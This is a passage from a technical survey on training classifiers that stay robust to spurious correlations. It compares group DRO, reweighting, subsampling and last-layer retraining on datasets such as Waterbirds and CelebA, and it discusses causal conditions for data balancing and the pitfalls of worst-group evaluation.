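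Here $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss on the $n_g$ training examples of group $g$, and $C$ is a constant the user chooses. The square root comes from the usual theory of generalisation, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 2$, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equally bad when the training loss of the small group is 0.23 lower.

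On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The constant needs tuning, because $C = 4$ overcorrected on Waterbirds and made the large groups less accurate. The adjustment would have no effect on ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

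The radii in the hierarchical sets of Jo and colleagues, which follow the same $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ scaling, need tuning too. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn such settings from validation data instead of training a separate model for each candidate value. One setting is a penalty $\eta$ on unequal group weights:

$$\max_q \Big\{ \sum_g q_g \hat{R}_g(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_g \Big( q_g - \frac{1}{m} \Big)^2 \Big\}$$

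For the four losses in the worked example, $\eta = 4$ gives weights of 0.13, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.13, while $\eta = 1$ gives 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 0. When $\eta$ is 0.3 or below, all the weight goes to the worst group. The method trains the last layer of the network on the training set and adjusts $\eta$ and the earlier layers to lower the largest group loss on the validation set, so it still needs validation examples with group labels.

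### Why the weights lose their effect

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the CelebA result is part of a general pattern. Its theorems cover any method that weights each training example and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, including group DRO and CVaR, even if the weights change at every step.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Suppose there are two training pictures, both of waterbirds with a label of 1. The three inputs describe the bird's shape, the background and a speck of dust that appears only in the second picture:

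$$x_1 = (1, 1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (1, -1, 1)$$

The first bird is on water and the second is on land. If all the coefficients start at zero, every gradient step adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the coefficients always have the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. Only $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1/3$ fit both labels. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same coefficients, which are 0.83 for shape, 0.17 for the background and 0.33 for the speck.

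The weights affect only how fast the error falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error on the second picture falls below 1% of its initial value after 15 steps if the picture's weight is 0.9, and after 152 steps if it is 0.1. After 15 steps, the model trained with the lower weight still has 63% of its initial error on that picture. Early stopping helps because it ends training while the choice of weights still makes a large difference.

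The same reasoning applies to any number of linearly independent inputs. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight converges to a positive value. Group DRO's weights can converge because the update multiplies them by $e^0 = 1$ when the loss is zero. To check this, they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

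For very wide neural networks, the theorem bounds the difference between the reweighted network and the one from ERM. If $d$ is the width of the layers, their outputs on any new input eventually differ by at most an amount of order $d^{-1/4}$, which vanishes as the network grows. Adding a weight penalty changes the bound to order

$$d^{-1/4} + \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the final training loss. A penalty can therefore make a substantial difference only if it leaves a substantial training loss, as it did in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. In the test with six digits, a small penalty still led all three methods to the same parameters, while one a hundred times as large kept the training loss above zero and led to three different models.

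Classification needs a different argument because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, its parameters keep growing, and only their direction affects its decisions. Zhai and colleagues show that, however the training examples are weighted, this direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

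Weighting the loss has little effect once scores are large, because the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly as $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the score for the right label. Multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect as lowering $s$ by $\log 100$, or 4.6, which matters when $s$ is around 5 but makes little difference when it is 500. If the loss shrinks more slowly, as a power of $s$, a weight has the same effect as rescaling $s$, so it still matters when scores are large. Another remedy is to divide the scores by a different constant for each class, which gives rare classes a larger margin.

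These theorems describe linear or extremely wide models after unlimited training. Real networks are trained for a limited time and may behave differently. The 17-point gap on Waterbirds shows that reweighting can still matter after hundreds of passes through the data. The theory helps explain why the effect of reweighting fades, but it doesn't prove that reweighting never works.

### Why a larger model can do worse

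A larger network usually has a lower average error. In a second paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks had a higher error on the worst group. They trained models of different sizes, using fixed weights that gave every group the same total importance.

| Dataset | Best small model, training error | Best small model, test error | Models that fit all the training data, test error |
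|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | More than 60% at the largest sizes |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

All the errors are for the worst group. The CelebA models were image networks of increasing width. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network, and the best classifier used only 90 combinations. Average test error fell on both datasets as the models got larger.

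Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the large models learn whichever solution requires the least memorisation, even though these models could have learned the reliable features and memorised the examples those features got wrong. In the bird example, a network that classifies by background must memorise only 50 exceptions to fit all 1,000 photographs, whereas one that classifies by shape must memorise 100.

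Weights don't change how many examples the network must memorise under each rule, because an example needs memorising whether its weight is one or a hundred. That number equals the number of training mistakes the rule would otherwise make, which is what ERM counts. The network therefore returns to the rule it would learn under ERM.

Removing photographs until each group has 25 does change the numbers. The background rule still requires memorising 50 photographs, but the shape rule requires only 10 on average. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced their datasets this way, worst-group error fell as the models grew, as the explanation predicts.

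They formalise the argument with a linear model that has one reliable input, one spurious input and a large number of random ones. In high dimensions the random inputs of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can use them to correct one example without affecting the rest. Each correction adds to the squared length of the parameter vector, and the max-margin classifier is the shortest vector that fits the data with a fixed margin. Using only the spurious input, or only the reliable one, gives

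$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{reliable}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared length of the random inputs, and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound applies to the shortest such vector. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution is shorter.

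By the resulting theorem, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a model without the random inputs can stay below a quarter. The theorem requires extreme conditions, with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception and a spurious input much less noisy than the reliable one.

Simulations showed the same effect under milder conditions. With nine ordinary examples for each exception, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at about 55%. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with pure noise or made the groups equal in size. Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts therefore depends on how rare the exceptions are and how clear the shortcut is compared with the reliable feature.

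*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, under unweighted ERM, some reliance on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when new data resemble the training data.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

In Zhai and colleagues' theorems, the final model depends on the training examples and the initial parameters, so better initial parameters could help where reweighting the examples does not. Pretraining provides these, but it isn't always enough. The networks in the 2019 experiments were pretrained, and group DRO still needed strong regularisation.

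More recent evidence comes from much larger models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of Meta's Llama language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and healthcare providers. The nine groups were types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Two of them accounted for more than 65% of the labels, and the rarest had 26 examples.

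Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the F1 scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.91 points for the main categories and 1.64 for subcategories. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and false ones. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drop to the exponential update of the group weights. Small batches contain few examples from rare groups, so noise affects the weights. Since the weights must add up to 1, raising one also lowers the weights of groups the model has not finished learning. In the worked example, the two easy groups lost almost all their weight.

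The paper's own method, STaR-DRO, smooths each group's loss over many batches, gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult, and never reduces the weight of the others. Averaged over the four models, it raised F1 by 1.08 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.20 compared with standard group DRO. It also lowered the groups' validation loss by 21.3% compared with fine-tuning and by 14.8% compared with standard group DRO. These figures suggest that standard group DRO had improved the loss somewhat while making the predicted labels less accurate.

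The groups in this experiment were categories of the label, so it tested whether worst-group training helps with rare and difficult categories, not whether it removes a shortcut. Stronger regularisation still helped in a separate comparison, lowering the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowing their range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

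## Comparing worst-group training with simpler remedies

Group DRO changes the weights of the groups throughout training. Importance weighting, an older and simpler technique, fixes them in advance. It minimises

$$\sum_g w_g R_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. The usual choice gives every group the same total weight, so each exception in the bird example counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph. If fixed weights led to the same model, there would be little reason to use the more complicated algorithm.

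### When fixed weights are enough

Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist for convex problems. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and that the uncertainty set and the set of allowed parameters are both convex and compact. For any DRO solution $\theta^*$, there is then a distribution $Q^*$ in the uncertainty set such that

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta R_{Q^*}(\theta)$$

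The proof uses the fact that, under these assumptions, it doesn't matter whether the model or the adversary moves first:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \min_\theta R_Q(\theta)$$

Let $Q^*$ be the adversary's best choice when it moves first. The right-hand side is then the lowest loss any model can reach on $Q^*$. The loss of $\theta^*$ on $Q^*$ is at most its worst-case loss, which is the left-hand side, so $\theta^*$ reaches that lowest loss.

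Suppose we choose one number $\theta$ for two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2 + 0.5$. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.5$ and losses of 0.25 and 0.75. DRO gives $\theta = 0.75$, where both losses are about 0.56. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 give the same $\theta$ as DRO, but we needed the DRO solution to calculate them. Sagawa and colleagues argue that, in general, finding the right weights means solving a DRO problem.

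For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed weighting that gives the same solution as DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This can happen with just three candidate models. The first has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never selects the third.

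Neural networks have non-convex losses, so group DRO could find models that no fixed weighting of the groups would find. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether it does in practice by comparing it with sampling from every group equally often. They tuned the weight penalty and the stopping time for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
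|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Weighting the groups equally achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets. The remaining gaps of 3.4 and 5.6 points are not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, whose standard deviations range from 1.1 to 2.8 points. The advantage of group DRO is clear only on MultiNLI, where equal weights made each of the 1,521 entailments with negation count about 23 times as much as under ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model then concentrated on this group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it lowers a group's weight once other groups have higher losses.

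### Balancing the data

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested simple methods more thoroughly, including reweighting, which samples every group equally often, and subsampling, which randomly discards examples before training until every group is the size of the smallest. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, trained five models with each, and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

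| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted groups | Subsampled groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting and below subsampling at 82.2%. ERM did far better here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. The wider hyperparameter search, which included batch sizes and more learning rates, probably explains much of this difference. Some of the advantage over ERM in earlier papers may therefore reflect how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

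MultiNLI may be an exception because its shortcut is rare. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model must learn other features to do well on the rest. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that complete balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 examples. Reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model sees the rare examples repeatedly but only some of the common ones.

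On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy with 224 of the 4,795 training images. One pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, versus 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also depended less on regularisation. Restricting the search to weakly regularised models lowered its average by 1.5 points, versus 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

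Group labels mattered a lot for choosing settings. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy, which does not require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM, even though ERM does not use group labels in training.

A more recent comparison also finds little difference between the methods on average. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results on six datasets, many of them from a 2023 benchmark. Worst-group accuracy averages 78.8% for group DRO and 78.1% for resampling, though group DRO leads by 3.7 points on MultiNLI and trails by 2.7 on CivilComments.

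### Does the balance have to be exact?

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, argue that unequal groups can work just as well. In their theoretical model, the reliable feature and the shortcut feature are normally distributed around values that depend on the group. In one case they study, either feature alone can separate its two values with 92.1% accuracy. If a classifier has no bias towards either label and gives the shortcut $\tau$ times the weight of the reliable feature, its accuracy in a group is

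$$\Phi\!\left( \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1 \pm \tau)}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sign is plus if the shortcut agrees with the label and minus if it conflicts.

Balanced training data give $\tau = 0$ and an accuracy of 92.1% in every group. Pan and colleagues calculated the average group accuracy for a wide range of other proportions, and a tenth of them gave 91.8% or more. However, accuracy in the worst group can fall further than the average. With $\tau = 0.1$, the average is 91.8%, which is 0.3 points lower than with balanced data. Accuracy is 93.9% where the shortcut agrees with the label, but 89.7% where it conflicts, which is 2.4 points lower than with balanced data.

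They also use the model to calculate which change in group proportions would raise average group accuracy fastest. On a variant of Waterbirds, duplicating examples to reach equal groups left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, while aiming for the calculated proportions raised it to 54.1%. The test favoured the calculated proportions, because they chose a starting point where the theory predicted a large advantage over balancing. The result is most useful when collecting data, because pictures of a rare group may be expensive.

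### Retraining only the last layer

Worst-group training could help a network recognise birds better, or it could only reduce the background's influence on its decisions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that networks trained with ERM already recognise the birds well (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022). They fine-tuned pretrained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background.

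| Birds on the expected background in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception in training could classify the birds once the misleading background was gone.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore propose deep feature reweighting, which leaves most of the network unchanged. A classifier network consists of a feature extractor $e$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer $h$, which computes a weighted sum of them for each label. The method has four steps:

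1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard $h$ and compute the features $e(x)$ for a small held-out dataset with group labels.
3. Draw a random subset in which every group is the same size, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features.
4. Repeat the third step ten times with different subsets, and use the average of the fitted weights as the new last layer.

We can work out what this does to the bird example. Let the shape and background features each be 1 if they indicate a waterbird and −1 if they indicate a landbird. On the original photographs, the best logistic regression has the score

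$$\log\tfrac{0.90}{0.10} \cdot \text{shape} + \log\tfrac{0.95}{0.05} \cdot \text{background} = 2.20 \cdot \text{shape} + 2.94 \cdot \text{background}$$

An image with a waterbird's shape on a land background scores −0.75, so the model gives "waterbird" a probability of only 32%. On balanced data, the best weight for the background is zero and the weight for the shape stays at 2.20. This raises the probability to 90% without changing either feature.

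Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training data. Exact balance seems to matter less, since Pan and colleagues used their calculated proportions instead in four such methods without losing worst-group accuracy.

### Are the features of group DRO any better?

If group DRO taught the network better features, its advantage over ERM should remain after retraining the last layer of both networks. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before retraining, and 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO afterwards.

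The study covered six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, which look very different from the photographs used for pretraining. After last-layer retraining, none of the specialised methods outperformed ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Group DRO was not compared on the X-rays because their training data had no group labels. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features.

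The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Fine-tuning a newer pretrained network, ConvNeXt, with ERM and then retraining its last layer gave worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Strong regularisation, which group DRO needed in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, did not significantly improve the features on most datasets.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed an easy digit as the shortcut and whose bottom half showed the object to classify. When the shortcut was always right in training, networks scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining still gave high accuracy if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if the networks had to tell cars from trucks. When the shortcut was wrong in as little as 1% of the training data,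 retraining could recover this harder feature too.

A network may also compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one, so *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) proposes using features from all layers.

These tests measure whether the reliable feature is present, but the shortcut may be present too. Park and colleagues plotted the features of Waterbirds pictures in two dimensions. After group DRO, pictures of the same kind of bird still formed separate clusters for land and water backgrounds, although less clearly than after ERM. The background was evidently still available to the last layer.

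### When balancing removes a shortcut

Balancing the training data makes the label and the shortcut independent, but a model trained on them may still depend on the shortcut. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when it does not. With $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the shortcut, balancing multiplies the weight of each example by

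$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

In the bird example, this is $0.25/0.025 = 10$ for the exceptions and $0.25/0.475 = 0.53$ for the other photographs.

Write $b$ for the features that relate to the label but not to the shortcut, such as the bird's shape, and $r$ for all the other features. Balancing produces the best model for every strength of the correlation if the original data satisfy two conditions:

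- Among examples with the same shortcut value, $r$ is independent of the label and of $b$.
- Among examples with the same label, $b$ is independent of the shortcut.

The probability of a label in the balanced data is then

$$Q(y \mid b, r) = \frac{P(b \mid y)\,P(y) \sum_z P(r \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{y'} P(b \mid y')\,P(y') \sum_z P(r \mid z)\,P(z)} = P(y \mid b)$$

The sum over $z$ cancels, so the background has no effect on the best prediction. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for this result, and the network must still learn the best prediction.

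Schrouff and colleagues tested four causal structures. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on test data in which the shortcuts are unrelated to the label.

| Causal structure | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shortcut | Unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Separate shortcut | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
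| Text causes the label | Only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Text causes the label | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Second shortcut | Balanced for one shortcut | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Entangled shortcut | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the separate-shortcut task, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The label determined the digit, the shortcut determined the colour of a patch of noise above it, and a hidden common cause linked the label to the shortcut. Both conditions hold here, and balancing worked. It also reduced how often a classifier could recover the colour from the network's last hidden layer, from 99.6% to 48.6%, which is about chance. Training on balanced data can therefore remove a shortcut from a network's features in a simple task, even though group DRO did not do so on Waterbirds.

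**Text causes the label.** The network predicted whether readers would rate a product review as helpful, and the researchers added artificial endings to common words as the shortcut. Since the text influences the rating, the second condition fails. If the ending usually goes with unhelpful reviews, a helpful review that has it probably has unusually good text. Balancing gives such reviews more weight, which creates a link between the text and the ending that the original data did not have.

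Balancing made accuracy almost the same with and without the correlation, but the model still performed worse than it could have. The fall from 65.8% to 57.4% overstates the harm from balancing, because the shortcut contributed to the higher figure. A better comparison is between models trained with a similar penalty for relying on the shortcut. Those trained on the original data did better across the test distributions than those trained on balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing for tasks of this kind.

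The researchers added a second shortcut to the digit images, a green cross on the left or the right. Its position correlated with both the label and the colour. Balancing the labels and colours left the cross usable as a shortcut, like the date stamp in the bird example. Adding the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

Something similar may happen in CelebA. Training on a balanced subset of 4,096 pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pretraining raised it to 72.6%, still well below the average of 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another confounder, although they found no other strongly correlated attribute in the balanced data.

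The last experiment used an entangled shortcut. The noise had one colour if the label or the shortcut was 1, and the other colour only if both were 0. The second colour therefore always came with label 0 in training, even after balancing. In the test, colour was unrelated to the label. A network that always predicted label 0 for the second colour would misclassify every test image that combined that colour with label 1. This probably explains the score of zero, since about 90% accuracy in the other three groups would give the observed average of 67.2%. The experiment shows that balancing was not enough, but without a result for unbalanced data, it does not show whether balancing caused the failure.

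### Which of these failures affect group DRO?

Schrouff and colleagues expect methods that adjust group proportions during training to fail in the same way when there is a second shortcut or an entangled one. If the proportions settle, the method ends up training on one fixed distribution. The researchers leave open whether the changing proportions early in training might help the network separate the features.

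A more direct reason is that the uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups, so the cross can remain a usable shortcut in every mixture. If no training group combines the second colour with label 1, no mixture does either, so the worst case never includes the images on which the network fails.

A simpler entangled example from the same paper shows that group DRO can reduce the worst-group loss while predictions still depend on the shortcut. Suppose the label and the shortcut are independent coin tosses, and the only input $X$ is 1 if either of them is 1. The best model for balanced data gives label 1 a probability of 2/3 when $X = 1$ and 0 when $X = 0$. Its cross-entropy loss is 1.10 on the group with label 0 and shortcut 1. Group DRO would lower the probability of 2/3 to 1/2, which reduces the worst-group loss to 0.69. But the average prediction would still be 1/2 when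 the shortcut is 1 and 1/4 when it is 0, because $X$ does not contain enough information to separate the label from the shortcut.

Group DRO could have the same problem on tasks where the text causes the label, because it also reweights examples by label and shortcut. Schrouff and colleagues did not test this.

Park and colleagues found one case in which group DRO clearly outperformed resampling. They removed one of the four groups from a set of coloured digits, so that one label appeared in only one colour and the other in both. Worst-group accuracy was 44.1% for group DRO, 16.3% for resampling and 9.7% for ERM. One possible reason is that, even after resampling makes the three remaining groups equal in size, one colour still always indicates the same label. Group DRO can shift its weight to the two groups that share a colour, which a model can't tell apart by colour.

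Group DRO had no such advantage when all four groups were present but colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. It reached 38.7% and resampling reached 45.4%, although resampling's result varied by about 10 points between runs. Park and colleagues' method adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the last layer from using differences between pictures with the same label but different colours. It reached 56.0% in this test and 59.6% in the test with a missing group.

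## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

The usual evidence that training has removed a shortcut is high worst-group accuracy, but this measures accuracy only on groups that someone has named and labelled. In the bird example, a rule based on the date stamp scored 92% because none of the four groups isolated the pictures with the wrong stamp.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also worsen other measures, such as precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this trade-off after training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 are ill. If it finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 healthy people, its accuracy on the ill and its precision are both 50%. A model that finds 18 and wrongly flags 98 is right for 90% of both groups, but its precision is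 only 16%.

### Changing only the shortcut

A more direct test changes the shortcut and leaves everything else alone, for instance by pasting the same bird onto another background. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a library for testing text classifiers, use the formal version of this idea, counterfactual invariance. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been with shortcut value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

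$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody can observe how a doctor's note would have read if another hospital had produced it, so a model can't be trained directly to make the same prediction for both versions. Tan and colleagues instead train for predictions that are independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. Under their causal assumptions, this is a weaker condition that follows from the first.

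Equal accuracy in every group does not prove that a model ignores the background. Suppose a model classifies birds by their beaks when the background is water and by their feet when it is land, and each cue is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The model is 90% accurate in all four groups, yet moving a bird to the other background changes the prediction 18% of the time.

When predictions do change, the direction of the change helps distinguish a model that uses land as a cue from one that merely has trouble seeing birds among trees. The first predicts "landbird" more often for both kinds of bird once they are on land, while the second mislabels both kinds more often.

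Where editing single examples is impractical, researchers can change how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label in the test set. Tan and colleagues measure the correlation between a yes-or-no label $Y$ and one of two data sources $Z$ by

$$\alpha = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

If 60% of the notes from one hospital mention drug abuse and 20% of those from another do, $\alpha$ is 3. At $\alpha = 1$, the source carries no information about the label. The same kind of test on the bird photographs would lower the share of birds on their expected background from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. The background rule's accuracy would fall with that share, while the shape rule's would stay at 90%.

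### Encoded or used?

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the shortcut from a network's internal features. If it succeeds, the features encode the shortcut, but the network may not use it. For example, last-layer retraining leaves the features unchanged, so a probe gives the same result before and after, even though the network's predictions depend much less on the shortcut afterwards.

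One can measure use by combining a probe with the network's gradient. Delzer and Bender describe how a concept activation vector $v$ gives the direction in which the shortcut changes the features $a$. The network's sensitivity to the shortcut is then

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

In the bird example, the original last layer gave the background feature a weight of 2.94. If $v$ has length 1 and points along that feature, the sensitivity is also 2.94. Refitting the layer on balanced data lowers the sensitivity to zero, although a probe could still recover the background perfectly. $v$ should come from examples with the same label, because otherwise it also includes the causal feature.

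### Sampling error

Rare groups are small in test data too. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 80% accuracy on 50 images, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, from 69% to 91%. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 680 images.

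Taking the minimum over several groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If a model is 90% accurate in each of four groups and the test set has 50 images of each, the lowest of the four measured accuracies averages 85.5%.

Repeating the training does not remove this error if the test images stay the same. *FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on satellite images from different ecological regions. The smallest groups in two of its test sets have 25 and 14 images. For the group of 25, one method scored 84.34 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three training runs. Training was evidently stable, but a different set of 25 images could have given a very different score. An accuracy of 80% on 25 images has a margin of error of about 16 points.

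### Choosing a model without restoring the shortcut

Researchers usually train many models with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) treat this choice as part of the learning problem and consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose. They compare three selection rules. The table applies them to the coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment.

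| Source of the validation data | Colour rule's accuracy | Shape rule's accuracy | Selected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments, pooled | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Only the last rule selects shape, and a user would not have the data to apply it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports that versions of a model with high validation accuracy did poorly in the test environment, and attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

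Selecting models by worst-group accuracy avoids this problem but requires validation examples with group labels, including enough from the rare groups. In the balancing experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was much lower when they selected models by average accuracy instead.

Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, was a surprisingly effective substitute for worst-group accuracy. It would not help with the 1,000 bird photographs, because the background rule scores 95% on each kind of bird and the shape rule scores only 90%. It may work better on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the smallest group is in the rarer class.

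### Eight training images in each rare group

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies on five image datasets under conditions closer to those in medicine, where data are scarce and the validation set has the same bias as the training set.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
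| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four have two versions each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have the shortcut value typical of that class. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so each rare group has 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images with a milder imbalance, which the researchers did not change.

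The researchers trained a network on each version with ERM, starting from random parameters, and kept the one with the highest average validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, it scored 97.5% in validation and 1.8% on the worst test group. Two brightness values define these images, so they could vary each separately and map the network's predictions, which barely depended on the square.

Five methods then tried to correct the same biased networks. Two were last-layer retraining and group DRO. The other three came from research on explaining a network's decisions:

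- P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the features.
- RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher identifies the alterations that left the true label unchanged, and these images join the training set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data. Every method except CFKD uses true group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine versions.

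| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last layer | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
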